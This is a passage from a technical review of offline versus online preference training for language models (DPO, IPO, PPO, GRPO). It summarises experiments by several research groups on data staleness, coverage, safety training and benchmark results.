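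On all four datasets, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, under both methods. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness.

### Replaying the online data

Online training might outperform offline training simply because a changing policy produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every batch from an online run, including the proxy's preference labels, and trained a new copy of the initial policy on the saved data.

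Training a new copy on the saved data in the original order reproduces the online run. The copy starts with the same parameters, so the first batch is on-policy for it. The first update then gives it the parameters the online policy had after one step, so the second batch is on-policy too, and so on to the end. In practice, the training statistics of the two runs agreed to within about 0.1% at first and slowly drifted apart, probably because of numerical randomness in the hardware, but the final policies performed similarly. The learning curves diverged sharply, however, when one or two batches were missing or the same text was split into different tokens.

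Tang and colleagues then shuffled the saved data. The responses and labels were the same as before, but most of the data's advantage over the original offline pairs disappeared. Chat Arena was a partial exception, with results much closer to those of online training.

Mild shuffling did little harm, but performance dropped substantially as the amount of shuffling increased further. Responses from a slightly older policy therefore seem to work nearly as well as fresh ones, which helps PPO because it makes several passes over each batch.

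Poor coverage, in the theoretical sense, does not easily explain the effect of shuffling. A pool of equal batches from 4,000 successive policies gives every response at least 1/4,000 of the probability that any one of those policies gave it. The coverage constant for each policy is therefore at most 4,000, whereas global coverage can require constants above 10¹⁷. However, this bound applies to the pool's distribution, not to the finite dataset, which has only a few sampled responses per prompt.

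The convergence theorem of Kim, Yun and colleagues does not predict the effect either. It assumes that each round of DPO exactly minimises the loss on its batch. A learner that exactly minimised the loss over all the batches together should do about as well, whatever their order. Order matters in practice because training takes a limited number of gradient steps, each starting from the current policy. In a shuffled run, an early step may compare two polished responses that the initial policy would almost never write, and a late step may correct clumsy ones that the policy no longer writes. On-policy data therefore seem to make optimisation easier, apart from any information they add.

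The idea for the replay test came from Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney's *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained two agents with the same loss on the same stream of data, which only one of the agents generated. The passive agent did worse, a result known as the *tandem effect*. The results of Tang and colleagues suggest that passive learning can be difficult even without bootstrapping, in which an agent learns partly from its own estimates of future reward, so its errors can reinforce each other. IPO does not bootstrap, so one might expect a smaller gap in preference training.

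### Who should write the stored pairs

To test whether better responses would improve offline training, Tang and colleagues used the final online policy to generate both responses to each training prompt and the golden model to label them. Offline IPO on these pairs improved the initial policy only slightly, and its win rate stayed low even though the policy that generated the data had a very high win rate.

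Tang and colleagues regard this as a case that existing theory fails to predict, but a result below μ's own level can be consistent with the theory. If μ can produce every response, the IPO minimiser maximises its win rate against μ, minus β KL(π‖π_ref). They read this as an improvement on μ, but it guarantees only a win rate of at least ½ − β KL(μ‖π_ref), which is the score for copying μ. With β = 0.1, that minimum is 30% if μ has a KL divergence of 2 from π_ref, and zero if the divergence is 5.

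They conjecture that the theory fails because, in practice, μ covers only a small part of the response space. A highly trained policy mostly writes polished answers, so its pairs compare good responses with slightly better ones. These pairs contain almost no evidence that the initial policy's ordinary responses are worse than both, yet training has to make those ordinary responses less likely.

In a further test, Tang and colleagues varied who wrote each side of a pair, with the golden model labelling all of them.

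| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline IPO |
|---|---|
| The original authors, whose responses the initial policy had learned to imitate | Among the best |
| The initial policy and the online policy after 800 steps | Among the best |
| The online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse than with the initial policy on one side |
| The online policy after 4,000 steps, on both sides | Only slightly better than the initial policy |

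A large difference between the two responses in a pair did not help by itself. Pairs with at least one response from the initial policy worked better, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the data being closer to on-policy early in training. Neither of the top two sources was clearly better than the other on every dataset. The comparison is confounded because pairs further from the initial policy also contained better responses. But if quality mattered most, the pairs from the strongest policy should have worked best, and they did not.

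### Policies that rank well and write badly

A policy can also be used as a judge by counting the response with the higher implicit reward as its choice. After offline training, policies agreed with the golden model on 60% to 70% of the stored pairs. Online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, but they wrote better responses. Among the offline results, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. A developer who monitors only how well a DPO policy ranks its preference pairs may therefore learn little about the quality of its responses.

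Separate preference models ranked responses more accurately than policies of the same size, reaching about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs. They were also more accurate on responses from the online run, but their accuracy there fell as the online policy moved away from the stored data. Accuracy on held-out stored pairs cannot show this decline. Part of the preference models' advantage may come from reading both responses together, though Swamy and colleagues' reward model also outperformed policies without doing this.

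Tang and colleagues found that no policy, even after online training, ranked its own responses significantly better than chance. If the golden preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the theoretically optimal policy would rank its responses correctly, so all the policies were probably far from optimal. Theorems about what the two methods converge to are therefore a poor guide to these runs.

The likelihood of the stored chosen responses fell in every type of run, most steeply in the offline runs. Tang and colleagues think online training improves writing more directly because the policy shifts probability towards better responses among those it is already likely to give.

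### A simpler loss and larger models

IPO and DPO are contrastive losses, which compare a chosen response with a rejected one. To test whether the contrast caused the gap, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a *Best-of-2* loss, −log π_θ(y_w|x). It trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair and does not use the rejected one.

Online training still did better on two of the three datasets in this test. On Chat Arena, the offline version was about as good, and slightly better at high KL divergences. The shuffled online data now gave roughly the same results as online training, so with Best-of-2 the results depended on which responses the data contained and hardly at all on when the policy saw them. A plausible reason is that imitating a good response is useful at any stage of training. Lowering the probability of a rejected response that the policy would never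 write is less useful, because the loss does not control where the lost probability goes.

Larger policies showed a similar pattern with the IPO loss. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy preference model. On two of three datasets, the gap between online training and training on the shuffled online data became much smaller as the policy grew. The gap with training on the original offline pairs shrank far more slowly, and it is unclear whether it would close. Coverage may therefore explain more of the difference in large models than in small ones. The larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, which weakens the comparison between sizes.

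These experiments used T5 models, an older family than the chat models in later work. Swamy and colleagues and Kim, Yun and colleagues later also got better results with on-policy data. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the gap between on-policy and stored data narrowed when the starting policy had written the stored responses, as the finding about who should write the pairs would suggest. But neither study's design separates the effect of the data's order from the effect of its content.

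### Where the best responses lie

The benefit of on-policy data also depends on the task. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied cases where the reference policy rarely produces the best responses. Unlike Tang and colleagues, they included PPO.

One experiment varied how on-policy PPO was by changing the number of responses sampled from the policy before each set of updates. Every update used 64 responses. If 64 were sampled at a time, each update used responses from the current policy. If 256 were sampled, PPO made four updates before sampling more, so the fourth used responses from a policy three updates old. The loss and the reward model stayed the same.

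They began with a small artificial problem in which each response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the true reward was known exactly. The best tokens were rare under the reference policy in one version and common in the other. With best-of-n training, in which the policy learns to imitate the best of several samples, fresher samples led to faster learning in both versions, but old samples did much less harm when the best tokens were already common.

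The next experiment used language models and a true reward that was easy to calculate because it depended only on response length. The policy was trained against a reward model fitted to preference pairs.

| Task | Best responses under π_ref | Stored responses | Effect of fresher samples on PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length: shorter is better | Rare | Similar to π_ref's output | Faster learning and shorter responses |
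| Mode Length: average length is best | Common | Similar to π_ref's output | Little or none |
| Skew Length: shorter is better | Rare | 95% artificially shortened | Larger gain in reward-model score than in Min Length |

PPO therefore does worse with old samples when it has to move far from the reference policy. Tajwar and colleagues saw the same effect on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a gold reward model in place of human judges. They tested two other online methods there: REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO that uses each sample once, and reward-weighted regression (RWR), which imitates the policy's own samples and gives more weight to those with higher rewards.

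On Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. Best-of-n training improved with a second pass but got worse with many. Tajwar and colleagues attribute PPO's tolerance of repeated passes to clipping, which stops very off-policy samples from contributing to the gradient.

Good responses in these tasks are rare under π_ref, but not absent. In the artificial problem, the published settings imply that π_ref picks the best rare token about two or three times per thousand. In the length tasks, each slightly shorter response earns a slightly higher reward, so the policy can approach the best response in small steps. The results do not show that on-policy sampling would find a good response that π_ref almost never produces and that has no similar, slightly worse responses to lead the policy towards it.

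### The effect of pushing responses down

Tajwar and colleagues use the term *negative gradient* for the part of an update that lowers the probability of a response. DPO applies one to every rejected response, and PPO applies one to samples with negative advantages. Methods that only imitate good responses have no negative gradient.

The first experiments tested the effect of pushing down the losing responses without any on-policy sampling. In the artificial problem, IPO found a better policy than best-of-n training or RWR on offline data. Adding a term to best-of-n training that pushed down the losing responses closed most of its gap with IPO. With language models, DPO beat supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses in Min Length and Skew Length, but the two were similar in Mode Length. DPO also gained more reward on AlpacaFarm and on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from several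 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Combining on-policy sampling with a negative gradient gave the best results overall. The next table gives results for the artificial problem with rare best tokens, with IPO as the contrastive loss, and for two length tasks, with DPO. Brackets show the spread of the results.

| Method | Reward in the artificial problem (higher is better) | Length in Min Length (lower is better) | Length in Skew Length (lower is better) |
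|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| On-policy PPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

The cleanest comparison is between the offline and on-policy versions of DPO or IPO, because the loss stays the same. On-policy sampling raised the reward in the artificial problem. In Min Length it made no difference to the final result but cut training time from 1.3 hours to 0.4. In Skew Length, training with on-policy sampling reached the shortest possible response, whereas offline DPO levelled off earlier, although with a very wide spread.

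The table does not show that methods with on-policy sampling always do better. Offline DPO gave much shorter responses than PPO in Min Length, and in Skew Length their difference was smaller than the spread. PPO also took 4.8 hours on Min Length, twelve times as long as on-policy DPO. These figures come from artificial tasks in which an empty response can be best, so they are weak evidence about how the methods rank on ordinary text.

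The behaviour policy can also affect whether chosen responses become less likely. On AlpacaFarm, with the small Pythia policy, DPO lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected responses. On UltraFeedback, with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues think this is because different models wrote the two responses in each UltraFeedback pair, which made them more distinct in meaning, and because the larger policy had enough capacity to treat them differently. The amount of data may also matter. In the artificial problem, IPO raised the probability of chosen responses when there were few prompts but lowered it when there were many.

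### Mode-seeking

Tajwar and colleagues explain the benefits of both on-policy sampling and the negative gradient by the difference between reverse and forward KL divergence. As in the derivation of DPO, maximising the KL-regularised objective minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(π_θ‖π*), where π* is the optimal policy for the reward in use. This divergence averages over the current policy's responses. Offline imitation of good responses minimises a forward KL divergence, KL(q‖π_θ), which averages over responses from a target distribution q that favours high rewards.

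The forward divergence is large when the policy assigns low probability to responses that are common under the target. Minimising it is *mode-covering*, because it pushes the policy to spread its probability over all the target's peaks, or modes. The reverse divergence is large when the policy assigns high probability to responses that are rare under the target. Minimising it is *mode-seeking*, because the policy can concentrate on some of the peaks and quickly stop producing bad responses.

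If the policy can represent the target exactly, both divergences have the same minimum, so the distinction usually matters only when it cannot. Tajwar and colleagues argue that it also matters before training has converged. Suppose that each response has its own adjustable score, p is the current policy and q is the target. With a learning rate of η, one gradient step changes log p(y) by the following amounts, plus a constant that is the same for every response:

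- forward: η [ q(y) − p(y) ]
- reverse: η p(y) [ log( q(y)/p(y) ) + KL(p‖q) ].

For example, suppose the policy mostly gives a bad response and there are two equally good alternatives.

| Response | p | q | Forward step, divided by η | Reverse step, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and fairly common | 0.30 | 0.49 | +0.19 | +0.75 |
| Good but rare | 0.05 | 0.49 | +0.44 | +0.21 |
| Bad and common | 0.65 | 0.02 | −0.63 | −0.96 |

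The forward step favours the rare good response, whose probability has further to rise. The reverse step favours the good response that the policy already gives fairly often, and it lowers the probability of the bad response more than the forward step does. A higher learning rate would make the forward step as large as the reverse step, but it would still favour the rare response.

The factor p(y) in the reverse step makes rare responses slow to gain probability, so mode-seeking alone does not explain why on-policy sampling helped most when the best responses were rare. Repeated sampling is also part of the explanation, because each update makes somewhat better responses more common, and the next batch contains more of them for the policy to learn from.

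The case for calling offline DPO mode-seeking is weaker, because DPO does not minimise the reverse divergence. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, for any policy, there are preference pairs for which a negative gradient widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses at least as much as imitation does. They do not prove that a given dataset contains such pairs. They also prove that the negative gradient makes the chosen responses more likely than imitation would, but only under the assumption that the gradients of the two responses do not overlap on average. Responses with similar wording often violate this assumption.

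With a learned reward model, mode-seeking training also moves quickly towards any responses that the reward model scores too highly. Tajwar and colleagues did not study how the quality of the reward model affects their results.

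## DPO and PPO compared on static preference datasets

A developer with a stored set of preference pairs has to choose between DPO and PPO as complete training methods, with all their differences combined. Xu and colleagues, whose theorem compared the solutions the two methods allow, also ran both on safety, dialogue and programming tasks and concluded that PPO was better throughout. Their safety experiments are the most informative about the behaviour policy because they changed the reference policy, the preference pairs and the source of the responses in separate steps.

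### Safety training on SafeRLHF

SafeRLHF contains more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each one records which of two responses is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each is safe. Xu and colleagues merged these labels into a single preference, choosing the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise.

The researchers started from Meta's Llama-2-7B, which they had fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data. They evaluated the results with two scoring models from the creators of SafeRLHF, which were not used in training. In the table, "Alpaca" is this starting model and "Safe" is the same model after further fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses. Helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, a model that SafeRLHF's creators released.

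| Method | Reference policy | Responses used for training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | Alpaca | All stored pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO | Safe | All stored pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO | Safe | Stored pairs with at least one safe response | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO | Safe | Stored pairs with exactly one safe response | 95.8% | −2.86 |
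| Iterative DPO, round 1 | Safe | New pairs from the Safe model | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | Round 3 model | New pairs from the round 3 model | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | Alpaca | New responses throughout | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO | Safe | New responses throughout | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The extra fine-tuning changes the reference policy and the starting point but not the preference pairs. It raised DPO's safety rate from 55.4% to 71.8%. Xu and colleagues attribute this gain to a smaller mismatch between the model and the data, but some of it may come from imitating safe answers. Their final results include a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, apparently the Safe model, with a safety rate of 52.1%. If so, the Safe model's safety rate was 10.5 points higher than the Alpaca model's before DPO began.

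Filtering changes which pairs enter the loss, but the remaining responses still come from the same models. A pair of unsafe responses trains DPO to prefer one unsafe answer to another, and removing such pairs improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing the pairs of safe responses raised safety further but lowered helpfulness by 5.3 points. Under the labelling rule, those were the only pairs in which helpfulness determined the preferred response.

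PPO depends on the same labels through its reward model. When Xu and colleagues applied both filters to PPO's data, the trained model's helpfulness fell to −8.04 and it often refused to answer. Refusals are always safe, and the reward model had learned only about safety.

Iterative DPO changes the behaviour policy because the latest model generates the new pairs. It also replaces the original labels with labels from a learned reward model and, after the first round, updates the reference policy. The first round gives the cleanest comparison because the reference is the Safe model in both cases. Switching from stored pairs to new ones in that round raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 86.7%, but helpfulness fell from −1.62 to −3.22.

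After four rounds, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but far less helpful. PPO reached a helpfulness score of 4.47 from the same Safe model. Both methods used a learned reward model and responses from the model being trained, so a lack of such responses cannot explain the gap. However, iterative DPO's data were staler than PPO's because they were collected in four large rounds. Xu and colleagues do not identify the cause of the gap.

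They also conclude that a mismatch between the reference policy and the data harms DPO more than PPO. The safety rates are consistent with this conclusion, but PPO's was already 99.5%, which left almost no room to improve. The extra fine-tuning raised helpfulness by 2.6 points for DPO and 2.8 for PPO.

A programming experiment supports their conclusion better. On APPS, a set of coding problems, they replaced a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter reference model with one that had only been pretrained. The share of problems that DPO solved within five attempts fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell from 15.1% to 13.8%.

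### A small lead in dialogue and a large one in programming

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons (HH-RLHF). Average scores from a separate OpenAssistant reward model were 0.532 before preference training, 0.611 after DPO, 0.678 after iterative DPO and 0.718 after PPO. By this measure, PPO improved on the starting model more than twice as much as DPO did.

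The difference was smaller when GPT-4 judged the replies. Against the dataset's chosen replies, DPO won 55% of the time and PPO 57%. Compared directly on 100 queries, PPO won 42 times and DPO 30, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human raters also preferred PPO, by 45% to 29%. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36 to 28 according to GPT-4 and 38% to 33% according to human raters.

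Both methods lost much of their benefit when the training data covered less. When training used only one of the dataset's helpfulness subsets, PPO's reward score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's fell to 0.544, barely above the starting model's.

DPO and PPO differed most on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, a model writes 1,000 programs, checks them against public tests and submits ten to hidden tests. Xu and colleagues used a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model.

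| Training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% |
| DPO on stored programs | 0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

DPO learned from pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one pass the model wrote many meaningless code fragments. PPO received a reward of 10 when a program it wrote passed every test and 0 otherwise. PPO therefore got test results for the new programs it wrote throughout training, while DPO had results only for the programs in the dataset.

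PPO with a reward model fitted to the stored programs would have been a fairer comparison. PPO also avoids over-optimising a learned score when its reward is the test results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they used the true reward but do not think it affects their conclusions. The 22-point gap is evidence for PPO where programs can be checked automatically, but it is much weaker evidence about PPO on stored human preferences.

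Iterative DPO had test results for its own programs too, which makes its poor score harder to dismiss. It also scored below the fine-tuned starting model on APPS at all three model sizes. But it used only five programs per problem, and if all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen response, which made those pairs partly off-policy. Xu and colleagues also stopped DPO after one epoch on code because it was making the model worse, while PPO ran for 16.

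PPO's advantage on APPS grew with model size. On introductory problems, PPO raised the 34-billion-parameter model's score from 38.6% to 44.4%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 30.0% to 29.4%.

### PPO before and after tuning

Xu and colleagues obtained these PPO scores after improving the method in three ways. They normalised the advantages within each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, raised the batch size from 64 to 512 responses, and slowly updated the reference policy as a moving average of the current policy's parameters. The table shows the results as these changes are added one at a time. The CodeContests column gives the share of problems solved within 1,000 attempts.

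| Model | HH-RLHF reward score | APPS introductory problems, five attempts | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With the larger batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With the moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

In dialogue, even baseline PPO scored higher than iterative DPO, which scored 0.678. On APPS, baseline PPO solved fewer than half as many problems as the starting model and far fewer than iterative DPO, which solved 34.2%. A team that tried PPO without these changes could reasonably have concluded that DPO was better for code.

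PPO's moving reference also makes the comparison less direct, because the equivalence result assumes a shared reference policy and DPO's stayed fixed. Moving the reference made little difference in dialogue but added about two points on APPS.

PPO scored 0.705 on the dialogue data without the KL penalty, compared with 0.718 at β = 0.1 and 0.629 at β = 0.2. Song and colleagues' analysis gives the penalty on the policy's own samples a central role, but removing it did little harm in this test. However, the scores came from a reward model, which could have missed damage that people would notice.

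Ivison and colleagues found that a larger batch could slightly hurt PPO, because they increased the number of responses sampled at a time to 512 but kept 64 in each update. The later updates therefore used responses from a policy several updates old. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, and the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Xu and colleagues split each batch of 512 into four updates of 128, which kept the responses fresher.

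### Data, algorithm and reward model

Ivison and colleagues ran a broader comparison that gave both methods the same labelled data. They began with TÜLU 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Before preference training, it averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| From the worst to the best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 | 61.0 |
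| From DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| From a 13B to a 70B reward model, with PPO | 62.2 | 62.8 |
| From one dataset to a mixture of six for the 13B reward model | 62.2 | 61.6 |
| Adding maths and coding prompts to PPO with the 70B reward model | 62.8 | 62.4 |

Dataset choice mattered far more than algorithm choice. With DPO, switching from HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback raised the average by about three points, whereas switching from DPO to PPO raised it by 0.7. The datasets differ in prompts, responses, labels and size, so the three-point gain does not measure sensitivity to the behaviour policy alone.

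In a smaller experiment on UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues divided the 17 models that had written its responses into strong, middling and weak groups and made a set of 10,000 pairs from each. DPO's average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. They infer that GPT-4's preference labels mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote the responses. All three sets were off-policy for TÜLU 2, so the experiment does not show how on-policy responses would have compared.

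PPO's average score was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and the mean difference was statistically significant. Averaged across the datasets, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but almost all of this difference came from one dataset of chatbot conversations. Training on that dataset lowered safety to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four, the methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

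A better reward model did not reliably produce a better policy. Choosing the best of 16 responses with the 70B reward model raised the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the 13B model. Using the 70B model as PPO's reward added only 0.6 points, mostly from school-level maths problems. On RewardBench, which tests how well reward models rank responses, the mixed dataset raised the 13B model's score from 61.0 to 79.8, but PPO's average score fell.

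Ivison and colleagues raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 46% to 62% by using unlabelled maths prompts and a 70B reward model for PPO. But the 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse with prompts from outside its training data, so new prompts are useful only if the reward model can score the answers to them accurately.

The pattern held with Llama 3 8B, where DPO reached 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model 65.8. (One sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead on Llama 3, but the scores show the opposite.)

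### From offline DPO to online DPO and GRPO

By 2025, many developers had replaced PPO with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a related algorithm without a value model. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with DPO on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

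The DPO runs differed in how often the model that generated the responses received the latest parameters. It received them after every update in online DPO, after every 5, 10 or 100 updates in semi-online DPO, and never in offline DPO. The starting model therefore generated all the offline responses, which gave offline DPO better-matched data than most public datasets would.

On maths problems, a program checked the final answer, so the reward was verifiable. On chat prompts, which have no single correct answer, a frozen reward model scored the responses. The first two columns of scores show maths accuracy, and the last two show results on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

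| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
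| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500, but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly on maths. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored 3.9 points higher than online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, but 5.1 points lower with an earlier version of GPT-4.

These results suggest that much of the gap between DPO and PPO-like methods comes from training on old responses, and that DPO's loss function is not a serious handicap. They also agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that slightly old responses work nearly as well as new ones. A delay of 100 updates did no measurable harm in maths, but it made training unstable in chat at the settings Lanchantin and colleagues used.

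The chat comparison isolates the effect of newer responses better than the maths comparison, because the reference policy stayed fixed in every chat run. In maths, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy during online and semi-online DPO but not during offline DPO. Without those updates, online DPO's answers could become very short and its accuracy could fall. The maths gap therefore reflects both newer responses and a changing reference policy.

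The results of Lanchantin and colleagues do not fit easily with the failure of iterative DPO on code, but their procedure was different. They updated the generator more often, and they skipped maths prompts that produced only wrong answers instead of inserting a solution from the dataset. Their GRPO runs also used strictly on-policy responses, unlike most PPO runs. These differences could account for the contrast, but no experiment has tested them one at a time.

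### Unfamiliar prompts and research agents

In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), offline DPO failed on something more basic than quality. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that set an equaliser. From about 90,000 user responses, they built a fixed map of which settings people liked for each request. GRPO used this map as its reward and DPO used it to choose its pairs, so both methods relied on the same preference data.

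The test requests were about vocal clarity, which the training prompts did not cover. Across the four values of β tested, GRPO gave correctly formatted answers 94% to 100% of the time, while DPO's rate ranged from 0% to 98%. On a scale where 1 is the setting users liked best, GRPO's highest score was 0.53 and DPO's was 0.33.

Stylianou and colleagues attribute the difference to online feedback. GRPO received a penalty whenever it produced an invalid answer, but DPO could drift towards invalid formats that were not in its pairs. This drift is an easily observed case of the earlier problem of responses that the dataset does not cover.

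However, the runs at β = 0 don't support that explanation. The standard DPO loss is log 2 for every policy when β = 0, so there is no gradient and the model should not change. The larger model also produced no valid answers at β = 0.1, where the loss does have a gradient, and only 10% of its answers were valid at β = 1. These uneven results may partly reflect poor tuning. The task, which has two-number answers, is also very different from ordinary dialogue.

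DPO was more useful after the model had learned the format through GRPO. Stylianou and colleagues sampled new pairs from the GRPO model, added the best settings from the map where the model had missed them, then trained on these pairs with DPO. This raised the best larger model's score to 0.60, but with other numbers of GRPO samples per prompt, the same procedure lowered the score to as low as 0.27.

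Offline training looks stronger for research agents, which search the web over many steps before they answer. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 recorded searches and then applied DPO to about 21,000 preference pairs. The fine-tuned model had generated both outputs in each pair, so the data were on-policy when DPO began.

The table compares the paper's agent, OffSeeker, with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. GAIA and the two versions of BrowseComp test multi-step research, and HLE is a set of difficult expert questions.

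| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker, fine-tuning only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| OffSeeker, after DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |

OffSeeker scored higher on GAIA and HLE and lower on both BrowseComp tests. On Chinese BrowseComp, it slightly beat WebSailor-32B, a much larger agent with online training, which scored 25.5. These results show that a good offline system can compete with some online ones, but because the agents learned from different data, they don't establish whether online training would have improved OffSeeker.

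OffSeeker achieved most of its performance before DPO, which added one to four points on each benchmark. The effect of online training on other agents varies widely. Zhou and colleagues list one 30-billion-parameter system that rose from 28.3 to 44.1 on Chinese BrowseComp after reinforcement learning, and a 9-billion-parameter one that fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

Their argument for offline training is mainly about cost. When they ran GRPO on an 8B agent, 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They put this cost at zero for offline training. Recording the searches required access to the live web, but other developers can reuse them without paying for them again.

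### Compute, tuning and the choice of judge

PPO also takes much more compute than DPO in ordinary preference training. For a 13B model on UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues report about 9 hours for DPO, compared with three days for PPO and another 10 hours for its reward model. PPO's average score was 1.2 points higher, but it took about nine times as long in total. They matched the labelled data across the two methods but not the compute.

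It is unclear how to compare DPO and PPO at equal compute. Swamy and colleagues found that more passes over a static dataset bring little improvement, and they can also lead to over-optimisation. A developer could instead spend the extra computation on a larger model or on new responses for iterative DPO, but the second option would no longer be offline training. PPO's extra computation is therefore partly what it takes to obtain on-policy data. A comparison of complete methods should count that computation against PPO, but it does not make PPO's better scores misleading.

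Tuning could have shifted the results in either direction. Xu and colleagues ran DPO with β = 0.1 and tried values between 0.05 and 0.2 on HH-RLHF. Ivison and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and 0.01 worked best. Xu and colleagues did not try 0.01, but this does not prove that their DPO was badly tuned, because the two studies used different models and learning rates. Xu and colleagues also used three algorithmic improvements for PPO and evaluated the checkpoint with the best validation score, which may explain part of PPO's lead.

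Evaluation with a reward model probably favours PPO, because PPO directly maximises a learned score. If the judge and the training reward model share an error, such as scoring long answers too highly, PPO will exploit it more fully than offline DPO does. The HH-RLHF results are consistent with this, since PPO's lead over DPO was much clearer on reward score than in GPT-4's comparisons with the chosen replies. However, shared errors cannot explain PPO's better results on coding tests, which are scored by running the program.

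A language model used as a judge can have the same problem. Ivison and colleagues trained their reward model on GPT-4's preferences, and the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which a GPT-4 model judges, kept rising over three epochs of PPO. In the same run, accuracy on school maths peaked after one epoch, and the ability to follow exact instructions peaked after half an epoch. The best stopping point, and therefore the size of PPO's lead, depends on which benchmark is used.

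Lanchantin and colleagues found a larger trade-off. Online DPO on chat prompts alone raised the AlpacaEval score from 32.0 to 62.8, but accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths together avoided the loss, scoring 65.6 on AlpacaEval and 57.3% on Math500. They did not report how offline DPO on chat prompts affected maths, so its lower chat score may have come with a smaller drop in maths accuracy.

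## When responses from other models work as well or better

Lanchantin and colleagues started from a model already trained for chat, whose own samples included good answers that could serve as the preferred responses in DPO. Weaker models produce fewer good answers, and some have learned more from other models' responses than from their own.

### Three models and two sources of pairs

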